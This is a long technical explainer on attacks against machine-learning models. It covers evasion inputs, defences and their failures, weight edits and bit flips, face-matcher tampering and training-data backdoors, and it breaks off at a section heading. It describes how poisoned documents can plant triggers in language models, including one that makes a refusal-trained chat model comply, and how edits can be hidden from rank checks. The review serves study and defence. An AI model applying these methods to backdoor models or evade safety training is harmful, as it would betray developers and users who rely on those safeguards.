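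A sticker on a road sign has to work under conditions that the attacker doesn't control, such as the car's distance and angle, the light and the quality of the camera. If an adversarial example only just crosses the boundary, a change in the light can make the classifier label it correctly again. Suppose such variation could move the toy filter's score by up to 1.5 in either direction. The attacker would then have to aim for a score of −1.5 instead of 0, which increases the smallest change needed from 2.33 to 8.5/3 ≈ 2.83.

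The standard way to build in this margin is expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses x′ to maximise the average of J(θ, T(x′), l) over many random transformations T, such as changes of angle and brightness. The result tends to be more conspicuous, but it works more often. Researchers have used black and white stickers to make a road-sign classifier fail under a range of physical conditions, and printed eyeglass frames to make a face recogniser miss the wearer or mistake them for somebody else. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because a detector processes many overlapping regions of the picture at different scales, and the attack has to succeed in all of them.

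### Attackers who don't calculate

Many attackers don't need to go to this trouble, because their changes don't have to be invisible. The guess in the previous section lowered the third feature of x from 6 to 2. That change has length 4, about 70% longer than necessary, but it still gets the message through.

The criminals who cropped and blurred phishing pages worked this way, and the incidents described later in the report involve more of this than of gradient calculations. Zhang and colleagues concede that adversarial examples had until recently been mostly a curiosity, since stickers or unusual inputs often have the same effect. They argue that hidden changes matter when a person looks at the same picture as the model and trusts the model's description of it.

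Resistance to faint noise therefore doesn't show that a classifier can resist evasion in general. The classifier might pass every gradient-based test and still fail on a cropped screenshot.

### Slowing the search

The easiest defences hinder the attacker's experiments without changing the model. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries would take about 167 hours, or a week, against a service that allows one query a minute, which gives the defender time to notice. With the 1,000 queries that Vassilev and colleagues consider typical, the attack would take less than 17 hours under the same limit, or less than two if the attacker has ten accounts. Some services can't limit queries, such as a monitor that has to inspect all of a company's network traffic.

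Hiding confidence scores forces the attacker to work from labels alone. On the toy filter, this raised the number of queries needed from four to 33, which is only a nuisance. A defender can also distort the scores instead of removing them. Random noise works poorly because the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a fixed distortion, which averaging doesn't remove. The paper tests this defence against one attack that averages and another that reverses direction when progress stalls. Judged by whichever attack did better, it held up better than two older score-based defences, though the paper notes that this doesn't prove its explanation of why.

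Searching also produces many nearly identical inputs, and OWASP recommends looking for them over a wide window in case the attacker mixes in unrelated ones. A single adversarial example is much harder to spot because the attacker has designed it to resemble a normal input, though visible patches are easier to catch. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors, and later work found that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

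Transfer attacks avoid most of these defenses because the attacker searches for a working input on another model, where the defender's rate limit, hidden scores and monitoring have no effect. OWASP leaves all three out of its recommendations for transfer attacks. The target model itself then has to withstand the altered input.

### Training on adversarial examples

The most widely tested way to harden a model is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

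max J(θ, x + d, l), taken over all changes d of size at most ε

The attacker's problem is to find the inner maximum, while the developer's is to find the outer minimum. The method takes a lot of computation. If the inner attack takes ten gradient steps, each round of training needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

Researchers compare the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It reports each model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still gets right under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 models from the leaderboard. The most robust model in each category had these scores:

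| Test images | Largest change allowed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An ordinary network usually scores close to zero on such tests, so this is real progress, but the model is still far from secure. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the attack lowers its accuracy from 93.6% to 75.3%, which means it succeeds on about one in five of the pictures the model would otherwise get right. An attacker who doesn't mind which picture gets through can try several. If each had an independent one-in-five chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed about two times in three.

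The hardening also reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 points less accurate on them than the best ordinary one, and the most robust ImageNet model was 12.2 points less accurate. Part of that gap reflects differences in design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust models lost 7.6 points on average on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit and 8.5 on ImageNet. For a filter that handles a million messages a day, a loss of that size could easily do more harm than the attacks.

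The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. Small differences between the top models' scores mean little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test images, which alone raised its scores by about half a point.

Perfect robust accuracy is probably impossible on these tests, because some of the attacks change what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed a few people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading model had misclassified. Based on their answers, it classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly keep their true class. The model's errors on those images therefore don't count as evasion. The study put average human accuracy on attacked images at about 90%, some 15 points above the best model in Bunzel's tables.

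A larger worry is that adversarial training mainly prepares a model for the changes its developers thought of. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites research showing that training against one type of attack usually weakens a model against others.

### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

A robust accuracy figure will be too high if the attack used to measure it is weak or if the defence merely disrupts that attack. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

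Purification, which cleans up each input before it reaches the classifier, shows how much this matters. Blurring and JPEG compression are simple versions. More ambitious ones use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The defender adds random noise to the picture and uses the model to remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's speckle too. Liu and Wei recount the testing of DiffPure, a prominent defence of this type. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Two later groups used stronger attacks and got 46.84% and 45.83%. Another group fixed the random numbers in the defence so that they could no longer disrupt the attack, and the figure fell to 16.8%.

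Liu and Wei's experiments undermine the intuition behind the method. In one typical setting, the attacked pictures were 1.08 from the originals before cleaning and 3.64 afterwards, so the generator moved them further away. The process did give some real protection, because with the random numbers fixed it squeezed neighbouring pictures together and so shrank an attacker's small changes. The spread around a typical image fell from 1.0 to 0.24. The rest of the apparent robustness came from randomness that misled the attack.

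People disagree about whether an attack that fixes the defender's random numbers should count. A remote attacker wouldn't normally know those numbers, so 16.8% is a pessimistic figure for most deployments. But the original 70.64% was wrong either way, because better attacks reduced it without fixing the randomness.

Newer papers test defences more strictly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences, and it uses a 200-step PGD attack that averages over 20 random runs. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack with fixed random numbers, up from a previous best of 39.16%. However, the designers of the defence ran the attack themselves, using an approximate gradient. DiffPure's history is a good reason to wait for tests by researchers who are trying to break the defence.

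*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It also reports that many of them can be broken by a search that doesn't use gradients, so a defence that only distorts the gradient may not stop even an attacker who knows less about the model.

Breaking a defence used to take an expert, so even a weak defence had some practical value. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the work by giving them the paper and code for each of 51 implementations of published defences. The best agent broke 21%. In a later version of the study (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% on its own, and several agents combined broke 37%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a defender shouldn't count on attackers lacking the skill.

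### Guarantees

Certified defences are meant to end this cycle by providing a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. For a linear classifier, the proof is the calculation at the start of this section. No change to x shorter than 7/3 can flip the toy filter's decision, regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge.

For large networks, the main method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change shorter than

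R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. (In practice the defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.) Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 × 224 photograph, a change of length 0.64 amounts to less than half a brightness step out of 255 for each number. The proof is sound, but it covers very little. More noise would extend the radius and make the pictures harder to classify.

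Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing certifies only some inputs and lowers accuracy. Formal verification, which uses logic to check a network's arithmetic, gives exact answers for small networks but is too slow for large ones. Both kinds of proof also depend on how the change to the input is measured. A certificate for changes shorter than 0.64 offers no protection against a sticker, a crop or a rewritten sentence. OWASP notes that attacks on certified defences exist. A certificate also applies to only one set of weights and no longer holds once somebody changes them.

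## Changing weights so that unaltered inputs are misclassified

An attacker with write access to a classifier's weights can move the decision boundary instead of altering the input. An ordinary email or photograph can then be misclassified, so the attacker doesn't have to write a convincing message that also has the feature values needed for evasion, or design a sticker that fools the classifier in poor light.

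The drawback of altering a weight rather than an input is that the change affects every decision the classifier makes afterwards, instead of just one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, call this the "global effect" and give it as one reason why weights are harder to attack than inputs. Their other reason is that a network usually has far more weights than an image has pixels.

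### Letting one message through

The attacker's message x = (2, 3, 6) scores 7 on the toy filter, whose weights are w = (2, −1, 2) and whose bias is b = −6. The easiest edit is to lower the bias. Lowering it by 7, to −13, puts x on the boundary at 0, and any further reduction makes the filter classify x as legitimate. But the bias is part of every message's score, so the other malicious message, z = (6, 0, −2), falls from 2 to −5 and also gets through. The filter now stops only messages that used to score more than 7, and its users would soon notice the extra spam.

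Changing the bias shifts every message's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Any bias low enough to let x through therefore also lets through every message that scored lower than x.

Changing the other weights can put the messages in a different order. If the attacker adds δ to w, the score of x changes by δ·x. The evasion calculation had the same kind of product, w·d, with the weights fixed and the input moving. With the roles reversed, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the shortest change to the weights:

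|δ| ≥ score / |x| = 7/7 = 1

The 7 underneath is the length of x, √(4 + 9 + 36). The shortest change points directly against x:

δ = −x/7 ≈ (−0.29, −0.43, −0.86)

This makes the new weights (12/7, −10/7, 8/7), or about (1.71, −1.43, 1.14).

| Message | Original score | After lowering b by 7 | After subtracting x/7 from w |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the attacker's message | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| z, someone else's malicious message | 2 | −5 | 2 |
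| u, a legitimate message | −4 | −11 | −6 |

The score of z stays at 2 because z is orthogonal to x. The first and third terms cancel in z·x = 6·2 + 0·3 − 2·6 = 0. For the legitimate message u = (1, 2, 1), u·x = 14, so its score falls by 14/7 = 2. This makes no difference to the attacker, because the filter already classified u as legitimate.

A stealthy attacker therefore looks for a change that overlaps with the target's features and little else. Even the x/7 edit has side effects. The score of a malicious message (1, 3, 6), which differs from x by one point in one feature, falls from 5 to about −1.7, so the message gets through. The score of a legitimate message (3, −3, −2) rises from −1 to about 1.1, which sends it to the spam folder.

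Such accidents are hard to avoid with only three features. The cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.58 with three features and about 0.04 with 512, where 0 means orthogonal. Real inputs don't point in random directions, but a classifier with many features still gives the attacker far more ways to single out one target.

### The general problem

The attacker can also protect particular messages on purpose. Suppose x must reach the boundary while z and u keep exactly their old scores. Then δ has to be orthogonal to both z and u, which in three dimensions leaves only one line to move along. The change (−0.5, 1, −1.5) lies on that line and does the job, but its length is about 1.87 instead of 1. Fixing the score of a third message as well would usually be impossible, because no direction would be left. (In practice the attacker only needs the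 other messages to stay on the correct side, which is easier.)

An attacker may also want to change as few numbers as possible. Lowering only the third weight, by 7/6, also brings x to the boundary. The score of z rises to about 4.3 and that of u falls to about −5.2, so both stay on the correct side. Like the bias edit, this changes a single number, but it does much less damage.

Zhao and colleagues combine these aims in one optimisation problem. The attacker has R inputs and wants the first S of them to receive chosen wrong labels tᵢ, while the rest keep their correct labels lᵢ. The task is to find the change δ to the weights θ that minimises D(δ), subject to

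C(xᵢ, θ + δ) = tᵢ for i = 1, …, S

C(xᵢ, θ + δ) = lᵢ for i = S + 1, …, R

D(δ) is either the number of weights that change or the overall length of the change. Strict conditions on the class each input receives make the search difficult, so Zhao and colleagues replace each condition with a penalty. The penalty is zero when the desired class has the highest score, and otherwise equals the gap between its score and the highest. Their algorithm alternates between pushing the labels towards those the attacker wants and simplifying the change, for instance by resetting its smallest entries to zero.

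The protected inputs are only a sample of those the classifier will receive later. If an attacker protects a hundred images, the edited classifier can still misclassify many of the next ten thousand, so experimenters measure clean accuracy on images not used in the edit.

### The first weight attacks

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) introduced two attacks that correspond roughly to the two edits of the toy filter. A network with ten classes calculates ten scores and chooses the class with the highest. The single bias attack, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, raises the bias of the attacker's chosen class until that class has the highest score. The attack can also change a bias deeper in the network if the network's non-linear steps are of a suitable kind.

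For attackers who care about stealth, Liu and colleagues proposed the gradient descent attack. *SNIFF* (2020) likens it to the fast gradient sign method, except that it changes the network's parameters instead of its input. A basic step of this kind is

θ′ = θ − α · ∇_θ J(θ, x, t)

where J is the loss, t is the wrong label the attacker wants and α is the step size. This is ordinary training on one example with a false label. On the toy filter, the step moves w directly against x, just as Stern's training program lowers the weights of the rules that a legitimate message matches. Liu and colleagues then shrink the change by repeatedly setting its smallest entry to zero and checking that the attack still works.

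Neither attack was tested with real hardware faults. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) adds that the attacked networks stored weights at full precision, which makes the attack much easier. Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values.

*Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018) considers an attacker who can't alter the image. A face-recognition system guards an entrance, and the attacker has to stand in front of its camera and claim to be a particular employee. The attacker has already broken into the computer and can edit the neural network's weights, but the system must still work normally for everyone else.

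The method searches for new weights by trial and error, without gradients. The attacker picks one layer, adds random amounts to a random 1% of its weights, and tests the result on about 10,000 images. After a batch of trials, the attacker keeps the version that most often accepts the impostor, provided accuracy on all other inputs has fallen by no more than 1.5 points. The search then continues from that version with a different 1% of the weights.

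Dumford and Scheirer tried this on 150 pairs of impostor and victim, with 300 to 400 trials per pair. The unedited system was right 88.7% of the time. For 38% of the pairs, the search found an edit that made the system accept the impostor more than 15% of the time. For 15% of the pairs, the acceptance rate reached at least 40%, and a few edits reached 75%. A couple of hundred trials took 12 to 18 hours, even on graphics processors. These results are modest and describe only the best edit found for each pair, but they show that an attacker can sometimes find an edit that works by trial and error, without the kind of mathematics used in the toy example.

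Zhao and colleagues replaced trial and error with an optimisation method and compared it with the attacks from 2017. Making a model misclassify one image with the earlier method lowered its accuracy by at least 3.86 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2.35 points on CIFAR-10. The new method lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 points on CIFAR-10.

Changing only the biases of the last layer worked in tests with one or two images, but never with four or more that had different target labels. The reason is probably the same as in the toy filter: a bias shifts one class's score by the same amount for every image. Changing the weights of the last layer worked for all eight images in the same test.

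The accuracy that remained depended heavily on how many other images the attack protected. The digit network started at 99.5%:

| Images the attacker wants misclassified | Accuracy with 50 images in the calculation | With 200 images | With 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 16 | 29.7% | 92.6% | 96.9% |

An attacker with few sample images may thus get the chosen error but also ruin the classifier. Zhao and colleagues also found that, however many errors they asked for, only about ten succeeded when they edited the last layer. Forcing a single error changed 222 of that layer's 2,010 parameters, even with no protected images. The limit of about ten applies to those small networks, but any layer should have some limit, just as the toy filter had no directions left after two protected messages.

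### A handful of flipped bits

Later researchers counted changed bits instead of changed weights, because an attacker who tampers with memory changes one bit at a time. In the 8-bit format, changing a single bit can change a weight greatly. Seven of the bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, the eighth is worth −128, and the computer multiplies their sum by a fixed step size to get the weight.

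Suppose the toy filter uses a step size of 1/32. Its third weight, 2, is then stored as the integer 64, which is 01000000 in binary. If an attacker flips the only 1, the weight becomes 0. The score of x falls from 7 to −5, while z rises from 2 to 6 and u falls from −4 to −6. The filter now lets x, the attacker's message, through and still classifies z and u correctly.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, developed a method for finding such bits in a real network. They consider only the last-layer weights behind two scores, those of the correct class and the class the attacker wants. If b̂ stands for the new bits, the attacker minimises

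L₁(b̂) + λ · L₂(b̂), with at most k bits flipped

L₁ is zero once the target image gets the wrong label by a set margin. L₂ is the network's ordinary loss on a few hundred correctly labeled images, and λ sets how heavily that loss counts. Gradient methods need variables that can change smoothly, but a bit can only be 0 or 1. The attack therefore lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1, and requires the full list of values to lie at a fixed distance from the point where every value is one half. Within this range, only lists made entirely of 0s and 1s are that far away, so the search ends on valid bits.

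The attack was run separately on each of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, using an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a common network. The network's accuracy before the attack was 69.50%.

| Method | Attack success rate | Average bits flipped | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining of the last layer | 100% | 277,424 | 59.33% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 99.7% | 441 | 69.27% |
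| Liu and colleagues' gradient descent attack | 100% | 18.5 | 69.26% |
| Bai and colleagues' method | 100% | 7.37 | 69.41% |

A loss of 0.09 points amounts to about 45 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. But the edit changes the scores of only two classes, which have 50 validation images each, so much of the loss could fall on them. A defender who checks only overall accuracy could therefore overlook a badly damaged class. On CIFAR-10, where two classes make up a fifth of the images, the same method lowered one 8-bit network's accuracy from 92.16% to 88.20%.

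The figure of 7.37 flips also depends on the network, so such small numbers, though real, shouldn't be taken as typical of every classifier. Bai and colleagues needed about 70 flips for VGG, an older and wider design, on the same images. When Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) retested the method in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, it took 6.85 flips on a larger ResNet with ImageNet images. On their CIFAR-10 ResNet it took 73 flips and succeeded 97.2% of the time, whereas Bai and colleagues had needed fewer than six on their own.

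Dong and colleagues then considered an attacker who also trains the model. This attacker prepares a public version that classifies everything correctly, including the target image, and a hidden version that misclassifies the target. Training keeps the two so similar that they differed by an average of only 1.02 to 1.18 bits in the main tests. The attacker flips the differing bits after the victim installs the public version. Checking that version for planted errors before the flip would find nothing, because it doesn't contain any yet.

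This attacker needs access at two separate times, and the preparation is easily disrupted. After Dong and colleagues trained the model a little further on 128 ordinary images, the prepared flips worked in only about a third of cases. Accuracy after the attack also fell as the number of target images rose, from 89% with one to 76% with four.

*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method and shows that bit flips can also make a model respond to a trigger. That attack still requires someone to alter the input.

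### Editing a face matcher's last layer

Bai's method changes the model's output for one particular image. An attacker who wants to avoid being recognized by a camera needs a weight edit that works on every photograph of a person, including ones not yet taken. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) shows how to do this with a single matrix multiplication.

A face matcher decides whether two photographs show the same person, without using a fixed list of people. FaceNet, the system attacked, turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Two photographs match if the angle between their arrows is smaller than a threshold. Training makes the arrows for one person point in similar directions, so they form a narrow cone, and the cones of different people are almost perpendicular to one another.

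To "shatter" a person, the attacker erases the direction in which that person's cone points. Suppose arrows have only three numbers, and two photographs of one man give (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The angle between them is about 8 degrees, so they match. Erasing the first number removes what the photographs have in common and leaves only their accidental differences, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. Arrows nearly perpendicular to the man's hardly change.

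In symbols, if v is an arrow of length 1 along the middle of the person's cone and W is the matrix of weights in the last layer, the edit is

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. This follows the same principle as subtracting x/7 from w, because the change overlaps with the target and with little else.

To merge two people, the attacker removes the direction in which they differ. If one person's cone points along (1, 0, 0) and the other's along (0, 1, 0), removing the direction (1, −1, 0) sends both to (0.5, 0.5, 0). A third person at (0, 0, 1) is unaffected. Removing the direction also shortens the merged vectors, which widens the angles between them, so the merged cone may be too wide to count as one person. Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by stretching the space along the merged direction, usually by a factor of about √2.

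The two edits are useful for different crimes. Shattering stops a person from matching a photograph on a watchlist and stops a network of street cameras from linking sightings of them. It also stops them from matching their own passport, so it doesn't help at an automatic border gate. Merging works there because it lets either person pass as the other.

The attacker in this study has only the network's design and weights and some photographs of the target. They don't know the matching threshold or who else will be in the database. They have no photographs of other people to protect, and they can't influence the lighting, the pose or the picture itself.

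Zehavi and colleagues tested two versions of FaceNet, trained on different collections of faces. In each test they ran 100 attacks on randomly chosen people. They calculated the edit from 90% of a person's photographs and measured success on the other 10%. They measured clean accuracy on 6,000 pairs of photographs of other people, half of them matching. One set of pairs was a standard benchmark, and the other was harder because it paired people who look alike.

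| FaceNet version and test pairs | Clean accuracy before | After shattering | Shattering success | After merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, standard | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, standard | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, look-alikes | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, look-alikes | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

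An attack succeeded if the edited system gave the wrong answer for a pair of unaltered photographs. Shattering, which stops the system from matching photographs of the same person, worked almost every time. Merging, which makes it match photographs of two different people, was less reliable. The look-alike pairs require a stricter threshold, so two photographs have to be more similar to match, which makes shattering easier and merging harder. A strict threshold therefore gives an operator some protection against impersonation but none against people who want to avoid being recognized.

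The study's best-known figures come from celebrities. Shattering ten of them, one at a time, succeeded between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.10 points. Merging four pairs of people who look nothing alike, such as Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, succeeded between 98.14% and 98.47% of the time. Merging randomly chosen people succeeded 94.82% of the time on average, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. That is still far above the success rate of Dumford and Scheirer's random search, which Zehavi and colleagues put at about 37% on average.

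One model can hold several edits, and different attackers could make them at different times without knowing about one another. With all ten celebrities shattered in one model, the lowest success rate was 96.39%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.48 points to 98.87%. Each edit uses up one of the 512 dimensions, so a model can hold many edits but not an unlimited number.

The edit leaves a trace because erasing a direction lowers the rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions it can produce) from 512 to 511, and training alone almost never causes such a drop. Zehavi and colleagues also describe how to hide it. The last layer takes in many more numbers than it puts out, so the attacker can replace the erased direction with one that the original layer ignored. This returns the rank to 512 without restoring the target's features.

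### What the attacker has to know

All of these targeted edits require the attacker to choose the victim input, or at least the person, beforehand. This is easy for a spammer, who can send the same message again. It is harder with a camera, which never takes exactly the same picture twice. If such variation could move the score of x by 1.5 in either direction, the shortest edit to the toy filter would grow from 1 to 8.5/7 ≈ 1.21, and longer edits tend to have more side effects. An attacker also can't quietly let through a stranger's future email without some idea of what it will contain.

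Most of the attacks also need read access. In the toy filter, the direction of the shortest edit depends only on x, so the attacker knows it without seeing the weights. But the size of the edit depends on the score, and the attacker has to know that the third weight is currently 2 to work out that it should become 8/7. In a deep network, even the direction depends on the weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier attacks on networks in 8-bit and similar formats require the exact weights and some test data. A list of bits to flip also goes out of date if the victim trains the model further.

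Read access is easy to get when the model is public, but Abumandour and colleagues show that an attacker can do serious harm without it. Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets the few numbers, such as the biases, that networks with 8-bit weights usually keep in a longer format. The attacker needs to know the network's design to locate these numbers, but doesn't need to know their values. The attacker then flips whichever bits in them can be flipped.

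In the toy filter, for example, the bias of −6 is the integer −192 at a step size of 1/32. If the filter stores that as a 32-bit integer, flipping the first bit changes the bias to about +67 million, so every message goes to the spam folder. Flipping the second bit instead changes it to about −34 million, so every message gets through.

In ResNet-18, one random bit flip in these longer numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. Abumandour and colleagues tested six image and audio networks and four language models. When they could choose where to place the flips, between 81.5% and 100% of runs reduced a model to the accuracy of random guessing, and successful runs needed a median of at most 24 flips. Further training by the victim gave limited protection, because the attack doesn't depend on what the values are. Four of the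 six smaller networks still dropped to the accuracy of random guessing in every run.

CoarseHammer doesn't let the attacker choose which errors the model makes, though. Abumandour and colleagues class it as untargeted, unlike attacks that change the answers for specific inputs and preserve the rest. An email filter attacked this way might pass every message or block every message, and its users would almost certainly notice.

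## Backdoors planted by weight edits or poisoned data

A targeted weight edit works only on inputs that the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor with a trigger removes that restriction, because the attacker makes the model respond to a particular mark and can then add that mark to any input, including one written after the backdoor was planted. But the attacker needs control twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to present the trigger.

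### Planting a trigger and using it

Suppose the toy filter has a fourth feature, which counts occurrences of the string "qx7" in a message. Ordinary mail never contains the string, so the feature's weight has stayed at 0. An attacker with write access changes that weight to −8. The messages x, z and u don't contain the string, so they still score 7, 2 and −4, and a test on ordinary mail will show no difference. When the attacker adds "qx7" once to x, its score falls from 7 to −1.

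| Score of the attacker's message x | Fourth weight still 0 | Fourth weight changed to −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Without "qx7" | 7 | 7 |
| With "qx7" | 7 | −1 |

The message gets through only if the attacker has both planted the backdoor and put the string in the message. The thief from the first section could plant this backdoor by overwriting the weights of the company's internal mail filter, but couldn't use it because the thief had no way to send mail through the filter. The thief could, however, sell the string to an employee who does.

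Subtracting x/7 from the weights also changed the filter's answers for some messages resembling x. This edit has fewer side effects because it uses a feature that is zero in ordinary mail. It also works for messages other than x. One copy of the string lets through any message that scores less than 8, and two copies let through any message that scores less than 16.

In an image, the trigger may be a small square in a corner, a faint pattern over the whole picture, or an object such as a particular pair of glasses.

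### How a model learns a trigger from poisoned data

An attacker who can't write to the weights may still be able to poison the training data. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies these attacks by aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model's performance for everyone, for instance by adding thousands of legitimate messages labeled "malicious" to the training set. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs, which the attacker then doesn't need to alter. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify any input that contains the attacker's trigger.

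Stern's training program for SpamAssassin shows how a backdoor can form. Suppose the attacker gets a spam message containing "qx7" into the training set with the label "legitimate". The message matches three ordinary spam rules and a rule for the string, and the half-trained filter gives it a 0.5 probability of being spam. The program lowers all four weights by 0.05. A correctly labelled spam message that matches the same three ordinary rules then raises their weights by about 0.06 each, but it doesn't contain "qx7", so the string's weight doesn't change. As training continues, correctly labelled messages keep correcting the ordinary weights and leave the string's weight uncorrected.

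A neural network learns the trigger because relying on it is the easiest way to reduce training error on the poisoned examples. These examples look like one class but carry the label of another, and the trigger is the only thing they have in common.

### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data, which made attacks on language models look impractical. One earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in later tests.

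Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also varied the amount of clean data and repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

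The backdoor in this test made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared how unpredictable a model's writing was with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 in perplexity, the standard measure of unpredictability, as a successful attack, and the poisoned models ended training with rises of more than 200. They call this a denial-of-service attack, but it isn't availability poisoning, because the models wrote normally without the trigger.

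Gibberish is easy to produce and easy to notice, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. The figure of 250 therefore may not apply to every backdoor. A second set of tests is closer to classification, because the model in effect chooses between two classes, refusing and complying. The team fine-tuned the publicly available chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team greatly increased the amount of clean data.

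A backdoor planted by poisoning may weaken if training continues after the model has seen the poison, which matters to a patient attacker. In a third set of tests, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It worked almost every time at first, but gradually weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the training data, though they tested too few arrangements to explain why.

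### Writing a backdoor by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors by directly editing the weights of trained networks. Their attacker supplies the backdoored model, either by training it for a paying customer or by altering a model that the customer then downloads.

The method relies on the fact that a large network contains many neurons that hardly affect its answers. (A neuron is one of the weighted sums inside the network, and its activation is the number it passes on.) The attacker builds a path through these neurons from the trigger to the chosen class:

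1. Switch off each neuron in turn while testing the network on about 100 samples, and list those that accuracy doesn't depend on.
2. Find the listed neurons that react most differently to samples with and without the trigger. Increase the weights leading into them until the two sets of activations overlap by less than 1%.
3. Adjust the biases so that these neurons stay close to zero on ordinary inputs.
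4. Increase the weights that lead from these neurons to the score of the chosen class.

The third step also protects the backdoor from later training. If a neuron is inactive on ordinary inputs, training on those inputs produces almost no gradient for the weights the attacker changed. In image networks, the attacker can also replace a few of the small pattern detectors in the early layers with copies of the trigger's pattern, which respond strongly wherever the trigger appears.

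Hong and colleagues tried this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. The attacker needed 50 to 250 samples and no access to the training data. On CIFAR-10, 50 samples gave a 100% success rate, while ordinary poisoning needed at least 1,000 poisoned training images to do about as well. The edit took a few minutes on the simpler networks and an hour on the face recogniser.

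With write access, an attacker can plant a backdoor using much less data than poisoning requires, and has more control over the backdoor's form. But a supplier who delivers the whole model has write access to all of it. Other researchers asked how little of a model an attacker would have to change.

### From 84 bit flips to one

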